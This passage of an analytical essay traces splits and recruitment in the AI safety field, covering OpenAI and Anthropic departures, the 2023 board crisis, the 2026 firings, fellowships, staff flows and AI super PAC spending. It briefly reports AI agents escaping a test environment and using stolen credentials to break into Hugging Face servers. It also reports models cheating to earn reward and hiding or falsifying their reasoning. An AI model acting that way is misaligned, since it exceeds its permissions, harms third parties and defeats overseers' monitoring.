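Sutton and Chaves would look for a recent reorganisation and people with something to protect, and OpenAI had both in 2020. Amodei's conditions for staying were that he report to the board and be rid of Brockman. Nothing in the *Journal*'s account suggests that he offered to stay if OpenAI returned Microsoft's money. This looks like a dispute about control, but the board belonged to the original nonprofit and was responsible for its mission, so Amodei could have wanted to report to it for the sake of safety.

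Neither theory explains much about the podcast, the Obama meeting or the conflicting promises, which seem to have mattered a good deal to the people involved. Two executives who cannot stand each other often end up in different companies. But Amodei's resentment of Brockman does not explain why nearly a dozen other people left too, though friendship may help to. Colleagues called Amodei's circle "the pandas", because he had worn a panda outfit to his sister's costume-party wedding. In Hart and Van Vugt's investment game, players who had quarrelled over money chose to leave with those most like themselves. The OpenAI split resembles this, although its executives quarrelled over control.

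### The critics' case against Anthropic's founders

Some critics within the safety community think the founders did much to cause the race they said they feared. GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Amodei's team then built GPT-3, which had 175 billion. According to Hao's book, he wanted to train on all ten thousand chips of Microsoft's new supercomputer at once, at a time when researchers considered a model large if it was trained on a few dozen. Colleagues suggested growing more gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but hold back the release, and use its lead to work on safety.

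In January 2020 he and three other future founders of Anthropic helped write a paper on scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how much a model improves with more data, computing power and parameters. The paper in effect showed competitors that spending more would produce better models. He had also helped to develop a method of training models on people's judgements of their output, which began as research on making AI do what people want and later made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. *Gods and Demons* includes both among the safety projects that became the basis of OpenAI's commercial success, and describes how people who feared AI came to believe that Altman had used their work for the opposite of what they intended.

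Defenders usually argue that someone else would soon have done the same, so it was better for careful people to be first. Critics reply that Google, whose researchers had invented the underlying design, did not fully commit until ChatGPT succeeded in late 2022, and that nobody in China had paid for anything similar before then. If the critics are right, a more cautious OpenAI might have delayed the race by a few years, but it probably could not have prevented it altogether, because the method was simple and the results were valuable.

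This criticism also bears on whether Amodei left OpenAI over beliefs or control. Concern that it was training models too fast does not explain his departure, because he had wanted it to train them faster. He and Altman agreed about scaling but disagreed about how soon to sell the results and who could be trusted to decide. Amodei settled the question of who would decide by starting a company that he would run.

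### The board and the staff in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the nonprofit board that still controlled OpenAI's business dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid". Four members voted to remove him: Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who both had ties to effective altruism. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit and follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Sutskever changed his mind and signed it too. By the following Tuesday Altman had his job back, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four still on the board.

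The Free Press presented this as an ideological contest between effective altruists and e/acc, and reported a source's claim that almost all of the employees who threatened to leave were "of the e/acc mindset". A single unnamed source is unlikely to know the opinions of 700 colleagues. The employees also had a financial motive, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale at risk. Many were probably also angry that the board would not explain itself.

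The directors' motives are hard to classify. OpenAI hired a law firm to investigate, and according to the company's summary, the firm blamed a breakdown of trust and ruled out concern about safety or the pace of development. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* says the investigation cleared Altman of being manipulative and dishonest, but the summary said only that his conduct did not require the board to remove him. The directors' complaint was much like the one Amodei had made three years earlier, which makes his distrust of Altman harder to dismiss as wounded pride.

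As in the churches that split over slavery, OpenAI's formal rules were a poor guide to who had power. The board could dismiss the chief executive, but it could not make anyone work for his replacement. If the employees had carried out their threat to leave, the board would have kept the company's name and offices but almost none of its staff.

During those days the board reportedly asked Anthropic about a merger that would put Amodei in charge of both companies, and he declined. The merger was a chance for people who shared beliefs to come together, but not a very good one, because almost everyone at OpenAI was threatening to leave before it could happen.

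### The departures of 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team led by Sutskever and Jan Leike that would work out how to control AI much more capable than people. Both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had at times struggled to get enough computing power. He then joined Anthropic. In June Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with the investor Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, another former OpenAI researcher. They promised to sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence.

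Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, had left in April. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. His refusal is good evidence of sincere belief, because he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said that it would not take back anyone's shares.

Several people resigned within a few months of each other for similar reasons, but they went to different places, and no large group left together. Safe Superintelligence comes closest to a sect in the sociologists' neutral sense, since Sutskever was trying to restore what he thought was OpenAI's original purpose, without the products. The complaint about computing power fits either theory, because it was both a budget dispute and a sign of OpenAI's changed priorities.

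Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, left in September 2024 and founded Thinking Machines Lab, which she staffed largely with former colleagues. She had no public quarrel with OpenAI over safety. Talented people who can raise money often leave successful technology companies in groups, so OpenAI would probably have lost some groups of staff even if everyone there had agreed about AI.

### The dismissals of October 2026

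In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR, the independent evaluator, to investigate. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical contact, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

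OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three safety researchers it fired, in breach of its rules on handling information (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The company gave no details. It also denied that the dismissals were "about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

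The three replied in an open letter to the company's safety committees. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gave a separate explanation for each case:

- **Korbak** said on social media that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that OpenAI was still writing the rules for such an investigation while it was going on.
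- **Balesni** had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, which means that people can follow a model's reasoning closely enough to catch it misbehaving. He said that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- **Wang** said that OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. The company had given her access to the account for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to end it. When she clicked on a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

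They also denied leaking a story to *The Information* about a new design that would make OpenAI's models harder to monitor, and pointed out that the leak had damaged their own work.

Outsiders cannot check either version. OpenAI has named no specific breach, and the three can describe only what they believe they did. Their explanations also differ more than the headlines suggested, because a misdirected email has no obvious connection with METR. Perhaps one investigation found several unrelated breaches, or perhaps OpenAI wanted the three gone and used whatever it could find. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the three called the reasons pretexts, and that OpenAI repeatedly denied this. The three also feared that OpenAI would drop METR. That has not happened, and in November OpenAI signed an agreement with METR to keep assessors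 inside the company, though the agreement does not show why OpenAI fired the three.

The three were expelled from OpenAI, but they founded no rival organisation, and no group of colleagues is known to have followed them out. They still sounded loyal, and wrote that OpenAI's mission had been central to their lives. They ended the letter by recalling the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which employees had posted in November 2023 to get Altman back.

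An expulsion can still make a later schism more likely if the people who remain come to feel that they cannot make their dissent heard, as some of Sani and Todman's church officials did. Korbak and colleagues claimed that the dismissals had already made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI may have had good reasons for firing all three, but if the remaining staff believe the three were punished for dissent, the effect on them will be much the same as if that were true.

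### Dissent that stays inside

Anthropic has had its own dissenters. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at Anthropic and OpenAI for three years, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

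Many others seem to share some of their doubts. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported on 24 November in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. They gave two main technical reasons. First, developers train models by rewarding success, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating. Second, researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version.

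The employees disagree about what to do. Some think the problems can be fixed, some want to keep the strongest models for internal use, and others want the companies to stop training new ones. Several told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared the executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that Anthropic might slow down even if doing so hurt its own interests.

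All the critical sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so outsiders cannot tell how many employees "many" refers to. But the worried employees work at both companies, which is significant because if the 2020 split had sorted people by belief, they should now be at Anthropic and the confident ones at OpenAI. Anthropic may have come to resemble OpenAI as it grew. Both companies also hire from the same small field, and their researchers are seeing similar results.

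These employees have not split off to form another laboratory, although the identity theory might predict a schism because they doubt where their companies are going and feel that executives are not listening. One reason may be that a new laboratory would not give most of them what they want. Amodei's group wanted to build much the same systems as OpenAI under different control, and could do so by founding a company, which raised $124 million in 2021. That sum would no longer pay for training a leading model. More importantly, people who think nobody should train stronger models have no use for another company that trains them, and if they leave they can no longer see what the models are doing. They have more to gain by staying and pressing their case, as 394 OpenAI employees did when they signed a petition that July for a slower pace.

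## Recruitment into laboratories and safety work

Many of the safety researchers now at OpenAI and Anthropic arrived through courses and fellowships that effective altruists and rationalists set up. In 2008, a reader persuaded by Yudkowsky's posts to worry about AI could do little except donate to his institute or try to join its small staff. A student with the same worry today can follow a fairly standard route, though most who start it do not finish.

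### From reading group to job

People usually first encounter the arguments on LessWrong, in a university reading group or on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The organisation behind the podcast, named after the number of working hours in a 40-year career, gives free career advice and lists vacancies. Ahmed and her colleagues counted such advice among the things that hold the AI safety community together.

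The next step is often a course, such as those run online by the nonprofit BlueDot Impact, in which students read the main arguments and discuss them in small groups. Longterm Wiki reports that 37 per cent of BlueDot's 2022 students work full-time in AI safety. But many of those early students had probably already decided to enter the field, so the figure is a poor guide to the odds for someone who signs up now.

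The next step is a fellowship. MATS is the largest, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast that MATS sponsors. The program pairs beginners with established researchers for about three months. For summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow $15,000, another $12,000 for computing, and free housing and meals.

About 2,200 people applied that summer, and MATS has published an account of how it chose among them. A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short. On the track for experimental research, it then helped to score the rest:

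score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills.

About 600 people then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them, and MATS made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 initial applicants. None of the three scores appears to measure whether an applicant agrees with the mentors about how dangerous AI is, although applicants answer a question about motivation on the first form. Mentors are scarce because a senior researcher can supervise only a few beginners at once. MATS now runs three cohorts a year to take more people.

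Fellows who finish without a job sometimes live on a grant while they complete their research. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, nine of the ten respondents from one early cohort had received funding afterwards, compared with four of the 18 from the newest cohort. The newest fellows had less time to win a grant, but employers may also be hiring fellows sooner. The jobs are at laboratories, outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, or government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

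Asked in the same survey what they had gained, alumni mentioned research or technical skill 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. MATS concludes that connections and credentials matter more than skill, which is true only if the last three are added together. Even so, a fellowship seems to work partly as an introduction, because an employer who would rather message a friend than vet a stranger can hire someone a friend has supervised.

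### Where the alumni go

MATS says that 80 per cent of the alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security. More than 200 work at employers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, METR and the British institute. MATS does not break that number down by employer, so outsiders cannot tell how many went to the companies and how many to the organisations that check them. About 10 per cent of alumni have co-founded organisations, including Apollo Research.

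In 2024 MATS listed three alumni who described themselves as working on capabilities, meaning making AI more capable. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, and the third helped start-ups at a d/acc incubator. The number is small, but it depends on how people label their own work. One of the two at Anthropic wrote "Alignment and pretraining", which is hard to classify as either safety or capabilities work.

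Anthropic says that more than 200 people have spent four months in its fellowship since early 2025, working on safety projects that its researchers propose, with about $15,000 a month for computing. It says over 35 per cent of past fellows then joined the company full-time to work on safety. Anthropic can watch candidates work before hiring them, and the fellows get good mentors and expensive equipment. The drawback is that Anthropic now chooses the research questions of many beginners in a field that is supposed to scrutinise it.

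These percentages don't show how much difference a programme makes, because the programmes pick people who were already likely to succeed. MATS could measure this by tracking applicants who narrowly missed a place. If they entered safety work at nearly the same rate as fellows, the fellowship would mostly be selecting people who would have become safety researchers anyway.

### How many people work on safety

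According to EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, roughly 600 on technical research and 500 on governance and policy. An earlier count found about 400 in 2022. The 2025 figure covers organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, so it leaves out academics who study the same problems under another name, and it misses many Chinese groups. EA Crux Project also cites an 80,000 Hours estimate that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks.

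The newest figures cover only the laboratories. In a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) suggested that the people making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports her count as roughly 373 of more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

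The two counts must define safety work differently. The 2025 list included 15 technical safety researchers and 10 governance staff at OpenAI, and Olson found eight times as many six months later. Using her laboratory figures would raise the 2025 total from about 1,100 to about 1,400, which is still only about an eighth of the four laboratories' combined workforce.

The laboratories are also hiring heavily for other work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found that sales-related jobs made up a growing share of the openings advertised by OpenAI and Anthropic, particularly jobs for technical staff who help customers use the products. Advertisements don't show whom a company already employs, but if this trend continues, the safety teams could grow and still become a smaller part of each company.

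### Moves between the laboratories

The best recent data on staff movement come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten firms, excluding managers, interns and non-technical staff. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki's finding that, of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI.

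| Company | Arrivals for each departure | Average yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026), down from about 12 in 2023 | 27% |

The ratios depend heavily on growth, so they don't measure loyalty alone. Suppose two companies each start the year with 100 researchers and lose 10. If one company grows by 152 per cent, it has to hire 162 people, a ratio of about 16 to 1. If the other grows by 27 per cent, it hires only 37, a ratio of 3.7 to 1, although its staff are just as loyal.

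A fairer comparison works backwards from the ratio to the departures. For every 100 researchers at the start of the year,

departures = growth ÷ (ratio − 1).

This gives 152 ÷ 21 ≈ 7 for Anthropic and 97 ÷ 4.7 ≈ 21 for OpenAI. The calculation is rough, because it combines one year's ratio with several years' average growth, but it suggests that OpenAI was losing its researchers about three times as fast as Anthropic was. The venture firm SignalFire's ratios from a year earlier also favored Anthropic. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reports them as 8 to 1 against OpenAI and almost 11 to 1 against DeepMind.

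Much less information is available about xAI. Wayt, in *Elon Musk's xAI Runs on Ex-Google Talent*, used profiles and posts on LinkedIn and X to identify at least 40 former Google employees whom xAI had hired since 2023. That count covers all of Google, not just DeepMind.

Some researchers probably choose Anthropic because it takes the danger seriously, but job histories cannot show their motives. Meta, which has never emphasized existential risk, attracted nearly as many former DeepMind staff. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan about rivals' cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the race, and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. When people left Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab in January 2026, a former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2026) that the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise".

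DeepMind's staff also had a complaint of the kind Sani and Reicher describe. One former engineer said that people who arrived before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab" and then had to build products for Google. DeepMind had also tightened its rules on publishing research. Staff missed doing open-ended science; their complaint was not about safety. Most who left scattered among rival employers, though some left with friends. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) makes the general point that one prominent departure can set off others.

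More data of the same kind would not settle the question of motive. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, used about 535 million employment records and identified AI jobs by searching titles and descriptions for 213 terms. They studied only listed companies, up to 2022, so OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do not appear. They found that firms which had already hired many AI workers attracted slightly more than a proportional share of new ones. In the United States, ten times as many past hires went with about

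10^1.046 ≈ 11 times as many new ones.

Firms that became more central in this network were later worth more. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that good business prospects could attract both workers and investors. Job histories also don't show whether a worker believes in the company's mission or expects its shares to rise.

Comparing safety researchers with their colleagues would be more informative. If belief drives departures, safety researchers should leave a company they distrust faster than other staff do. A former researcher quoted in Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) said that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on AGI safety had left by August 2024. That looks high compared with the estimate of 21% for OpenAI's researchers in general, even allowing for the different years. So belief probably matters a good deal for the small safety teams and much less for everyone else.

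### Recruiting people who want to build

The accelerationist camp has no comparable series of courses and fellowships, and recruits mainly through investors, who offer money to people with something to build. Andreessen ended his manifesto with "It's time to build". Since 2011, Peter Thiel's foundation has paid young people, including Vitalik Buterin, to skip or leave university and work on their own projects. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the game of Go, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round.

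Few of these founders call themselves accelerationists, and their investors have little reason to care. People can speed up AI development whatever they think of e/acc, but a safety researcher who does not believe in the danger is unlikely to look very hard for it. The safety-focused camp therefore has more reason to teach recruits its arguments. It has also begun to copy the other side's methods. In autumn 2026, MATS added a track for people who want to found organisations.

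The start-up Mechanize shows how hard it can be to say whether someone has changed sides. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett founded it in April 2025 to automate all work, and it began by making simulated workplaces for training AI models. All three had worked at Epoch AI, which received much of its money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Some people in the safety-focused camp felt betrayed, because donors worried about AI had paid for expertise that the founders would now use to accelerate its development.

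Mechanize's founders could have defected only if they had first been on the other side. Barnett had argued publicly against an indefinite pause in September 2023, well before there was a company to profit from. Epoch AI measured trends and did not campaign for a slowdown, so its staff could disagree about the danger without having to settle the matter. The departure was not a schism either, because the three people who left together did not set up a rival research group or claim to be the true Epoch AI.

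This looks more like an open disagreement that became intolerable once one side had a product. The donors' complaint is still reasonable, since they may have assumed that everyone they funded shared their purpose. But they paid for research that anyone could read and use, including accelerationists.

### The argument over joining a laboratory

Safety researchers disagree about whether they should work for the laboratories. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Not every topic came up in every interview, but at least five experts thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed, and at least three complained that the safety community was too close to them. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think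 that something was going wrong". Nobody from Yudkowsky's institute took part, and its staff would probably have been harsher.

People who favour joining laboratories argue first that insiders can make products safer, and there is some direct evidence for this. One of Anthropic's fellows developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) using only a handful of examples. Anthropic says the method became a key part of the protections on its more capable models.

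But Anthropic wanted that safeguard anyway. Influence matters more when safety conflicts with the company's interests, and the record in those cases is worse. Leike said that his team at OpenAI sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI's staff forced the company to reverse a major decision in November 2023, but they did so to bring Altman back.

Another argument for joining is that the laboratories have the strongest models and the people who know most about them. This is true, and some research cannot be done elsewhere. But beginners can learn many of the same skills at MATS, often from mentors who work at the laboratories.

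The main argument against joining is that safety researchers have given talent and respectability to the race they fear. For talent, the founders matter far more than the staff. Concern about safety played some part in starting all three companies, including Anthropic, and Amodei's team at OpenAI built GPT-3. If 3.4 per cent of the laboratories' workforce resigned, the companies could carry on training models. Respectability is harder to measure, because one would have to know whether officials and customers trust a company more if it has a safety team, and whether they would otherwise have restrained it. One of the 17 experts thought OpenAI might have done good overall, because ChatGPT got governments interested in AI.

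Both sides sometimes forget how easily a company can replace a junior employee. MATS has 18 applicants for each place, so a laboratory will usually find someone else if a graduate turns down a job, and the refusal barely slows the race. A graduate who accepts adds only the difference between their own work and the next candidate's. The arguments for refusing and for accepting are both much stronger for senior researchers, who are hard to replace.

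Critics also say that employment changes what people believe. Staff own shares, make friends at work and sometimes sign contracts that limit what they can say about the company, even after leaving. These things probably have some effect, but no study seems to have measured it. A good study would ask people about the risk before they took a job and again two years later, and compare them with similar people who went to work in universities or government.

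The limited evidence does not clearly support the critics. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth to stay free to criticise OpenAI, and Mills found many worried employees at both OpenAI and Anthropic. But many of those employees were already worried when they joined, and might be more worried now if they worked elsewhere. Departures also make the evidence harder to interpret, because the more worried employees could leave ("evaporative cooling"), making the remaining staff more relaxed on average even if nobody changed their mind.

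The case for joining a laboratory is fairly strong for someone who will study how models fail and can publish the results, but much weaker for someone who will make the next model more powerful. That person has to believe that the world is safer if their company stays ahead.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A researcher can also work inside a laboratory without joining it, which is the role of the METR assessors whom OpenAI agreed in November to keep inside the company. But an assessor may have trained alongside the people whose work they are checking, or may hope to work with them next, because MATS sends alumni to METR and Apollo as well as to the laboratories, and takes mentors from all of them. Bank regulators have long had the same difficulty. American law makes senior examiners wait a year before taking a job at a bank they were responsible for, and METR and the laboratories could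 adopt the same rule.

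## Effects on public argument and politics

Few people outside the technology industry had heard of these groups before 2023. That spring, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, two public appeals within about ten weeks brought their argument to newspapers and governments.

### The appeals of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's March letter asking for a six-month pause collected over 30,000 signatures, including Elon Musk's. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) pointed out that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not signed. Yudkowsky didn't sign either, because he thought the letter understated the danger. He wrote in *Time* that preventing a catastrophe might require destroying "a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

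In May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, had kept it short so that people who disagreed about nearly everything else could support it. Signing required little of the companies, since the statement didn't mention a pause, and all three went on training larger models.

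That November the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that AI could do catastrophic harm. Britain also set up a public institute to test models. Vice President Kamala Harris objected to the emphasis on extinction, asking of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, "is that not existential for her?" (quoted in Wang, 2024, *Contesting AI Safety*).

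Politicians would probably have taken up AI in 2023 whatever the futurists did, because millions of voters had started using ChatGPT. It seems less likely that a government would have organised a summit around extinction if the movement as a whole had not spent twenty years arguing that it was possible. The movement's divisions also made the warning harder to dismiss as one firm's eccentricity, because distrust between founders had produced several competing laboratories and governments heard the warning from the heads of rival companies.

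### How many camps the press counted

Most of the early guides from 2023 described more than two camps, although people often remember that year's coverage as a story about two. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, a *Washington Post* guide from that April, described several "subcultures", called one a "sect", and warned that the groups were fluid and that insiders disagreed about basic definitions. It also reported a suspicion that Musk wanted a pause so he could catch up.

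Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (June 2023) described "at least three extremes": people trying to prevent doomsday, who had the most influence on the public story; Marc Andreessen, who wanted everyone to build as fast as possible; and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who was firmly critical of the industry. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (September 2023) described three groups: people worried about the far future, people worried about the chatbots and deepfakes already in use, and people interested in revenue or national security.

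The simpler picture took hold in November, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Reporters already had names for the two sides of the boardroom fight, since Andreessen had published his manifesto a month before. The *Economist*'s comparison with a religious schism and The Free Press's account of effective altruists against e/acc both date from that time. This is probably the clearest case of a split changing how people talked about AI, though that picture left out critics like Whittaker, who belonged to neither side.

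Academics were meanwhile arguing about a different pair of camps, the safety researchers and the ethics researchers. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, explained why it is wrong to stereotype ethics researchers as thinking the recent excitement about AI is hype, and safety researchers as thinking the danger is a technical problem. Both groups complain that technology companies don't take ethics seriously, both blame competitive pressure, and they support many of the same policies.

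They also list nine questions on which people in the field disagree, such as whether AI will soon do most economically useful work and whether openly available models are dangerous. If each had a yes-or-no answer, there would be

2⁹ = 512

possible sets of opinions. That shows how many positions are available, but not how many people hold them. If nearly everyone who said yes to one question also said yes to the next, there would still be two camps. Bristow and colleagues support their case with citations and examples and did not survey anyone. The nearest thing to a measurement is Roytburg and Miller's rough count of authors with mixed records.

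Even so, their practical worry seems sound. Political scientists have found that conflicts get worse when people sort themselves into groups that disagree about everything. When opinions cut across groups, there are more "surprising validators", people who can make a view respectable because nobody expected them to hold it.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the ethics researchers' main complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of present harm or as beneficial. Headlines about catastrophe made people worry more about catastrophe but no less about present harms, which still worried them more. So the complaint seems to be wrong about ordinary readers. It could still be right about officials, who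 have limited time and, at Bletchley, spent most of it on the most powerful models.

### What happened to the word "safety"

"AI safety" once referred to practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. By 2024 nearly everyone in the argument claimed to support it. Wang calls it a "boundary object", a term loose enough for different communities to work together without agreeing on what it means. He cites the Biden administration's 2022 blueprint for an AI bill of rights, which counted discrimination as a safety problem, and California's 2024 bill SB 1047, which dealt with mass casualties and very large financial losses. A biased hiring program could therefore count as unsafe under the blueprint but not under the bill.

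A vague term like "AI safety" helps people form a coalition, but it also gives opponents one target instead of several. In June 2024, after Jan Leike's public resignation from OpenAI, Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* compared the term to "election integrity", which everyone supports and each side defines for itself. That September, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. In 2025 the British and American governments removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes.

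The companies' positions on SB 1047 did not simply follow their interests. OpenAI and Andreessen's firm opposed the bill. After the sponsor amended it, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported it, although it would have applied to xAI. He may have believed in it or expected it to cause more trouble for OpenAI than for xAI.

### Two political funds

By 2025 the division had reached campaign finance. Leading the Future, a super PAC, started that August with about $100 million. Super PACs are American committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz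 gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were among the other large donors.

Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to oppose that network. Dario Amodei gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it went to elections. Each network had one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. Both networks were copying a cryptocurrency fund that had spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 rewarding friends and punishing opponents in both parties.

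David Sacks, whom Donald Trump put in charge of AI and cryptocurrency policy at the White House, wanted the same national rules as Leading the Future. Congress would not pass them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a plan to stop states from regulating AI. In December Trump instead ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Two months earlier, Sacks had accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

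The accusation predates the company's lobbying. In June 2023 Andreessen warned that regulation could create a "cartel of government-blessed A.I. vendors" protected from start-ups. How fair the accusation is depends on the law. New York's RAISE Act, which requires safety plans, puts its main duties on the largest developers, so it burdens Anthropic and spares small competitors, the opposite of what a cartel would want. A rule that made every company get official permission before training a stronger model would fit the accusation better, because it would help whoever was ahead when it took effect to stay ahead.

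### What the money bought

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in June 2026. Sledge found that they spent $21.3 million for or against him, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries:

21.3 ÷ 50.7 ≈ 42 per cent.

Stan's figures for the same race add up to slightly more. Public First spent nearly twice as much as its rival, Leading the Future, but Bores still lost. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million to defeat him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety. Its donors may have thought the spending worthwhile if it frightened other legislators.

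After that, both networks became more cautious. By late October only 5 per cent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats. The table below shows the Bores primary and the clearest results from November. The sums for New York and South Carolina come from Stan, and the rest come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

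| Race | What the networks spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary | Buckhout lost in November |
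| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in his primary | Ricketts won |

White puts the South Carolina figure lower, at nearly $4.1 million. She calculates that cryptocurrency and AI groups together were on the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Most of their spending was about cryptocurrency, including more than $64 million in Ohio, so the total is weak evidence about AI.

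Public First overstated its success when it called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that Democrats won control of Congress, and in such a year most Republicans in contested races lose, whoever pays for their advertisements. Most of the Republicans whom either AI network backed did lose. Public First's win in Colorado was over a Republican incumbent, so it could also have been due to the national swing towards Democrats.

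Voters were angry about AI, but mainly about things the futurists seldom discussed. Annie Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline" and beat her, and the same day voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Neither camp can claim to have started the anger, but it made the accelerationist case harder to promote, and in October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

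### The realignment of 2026

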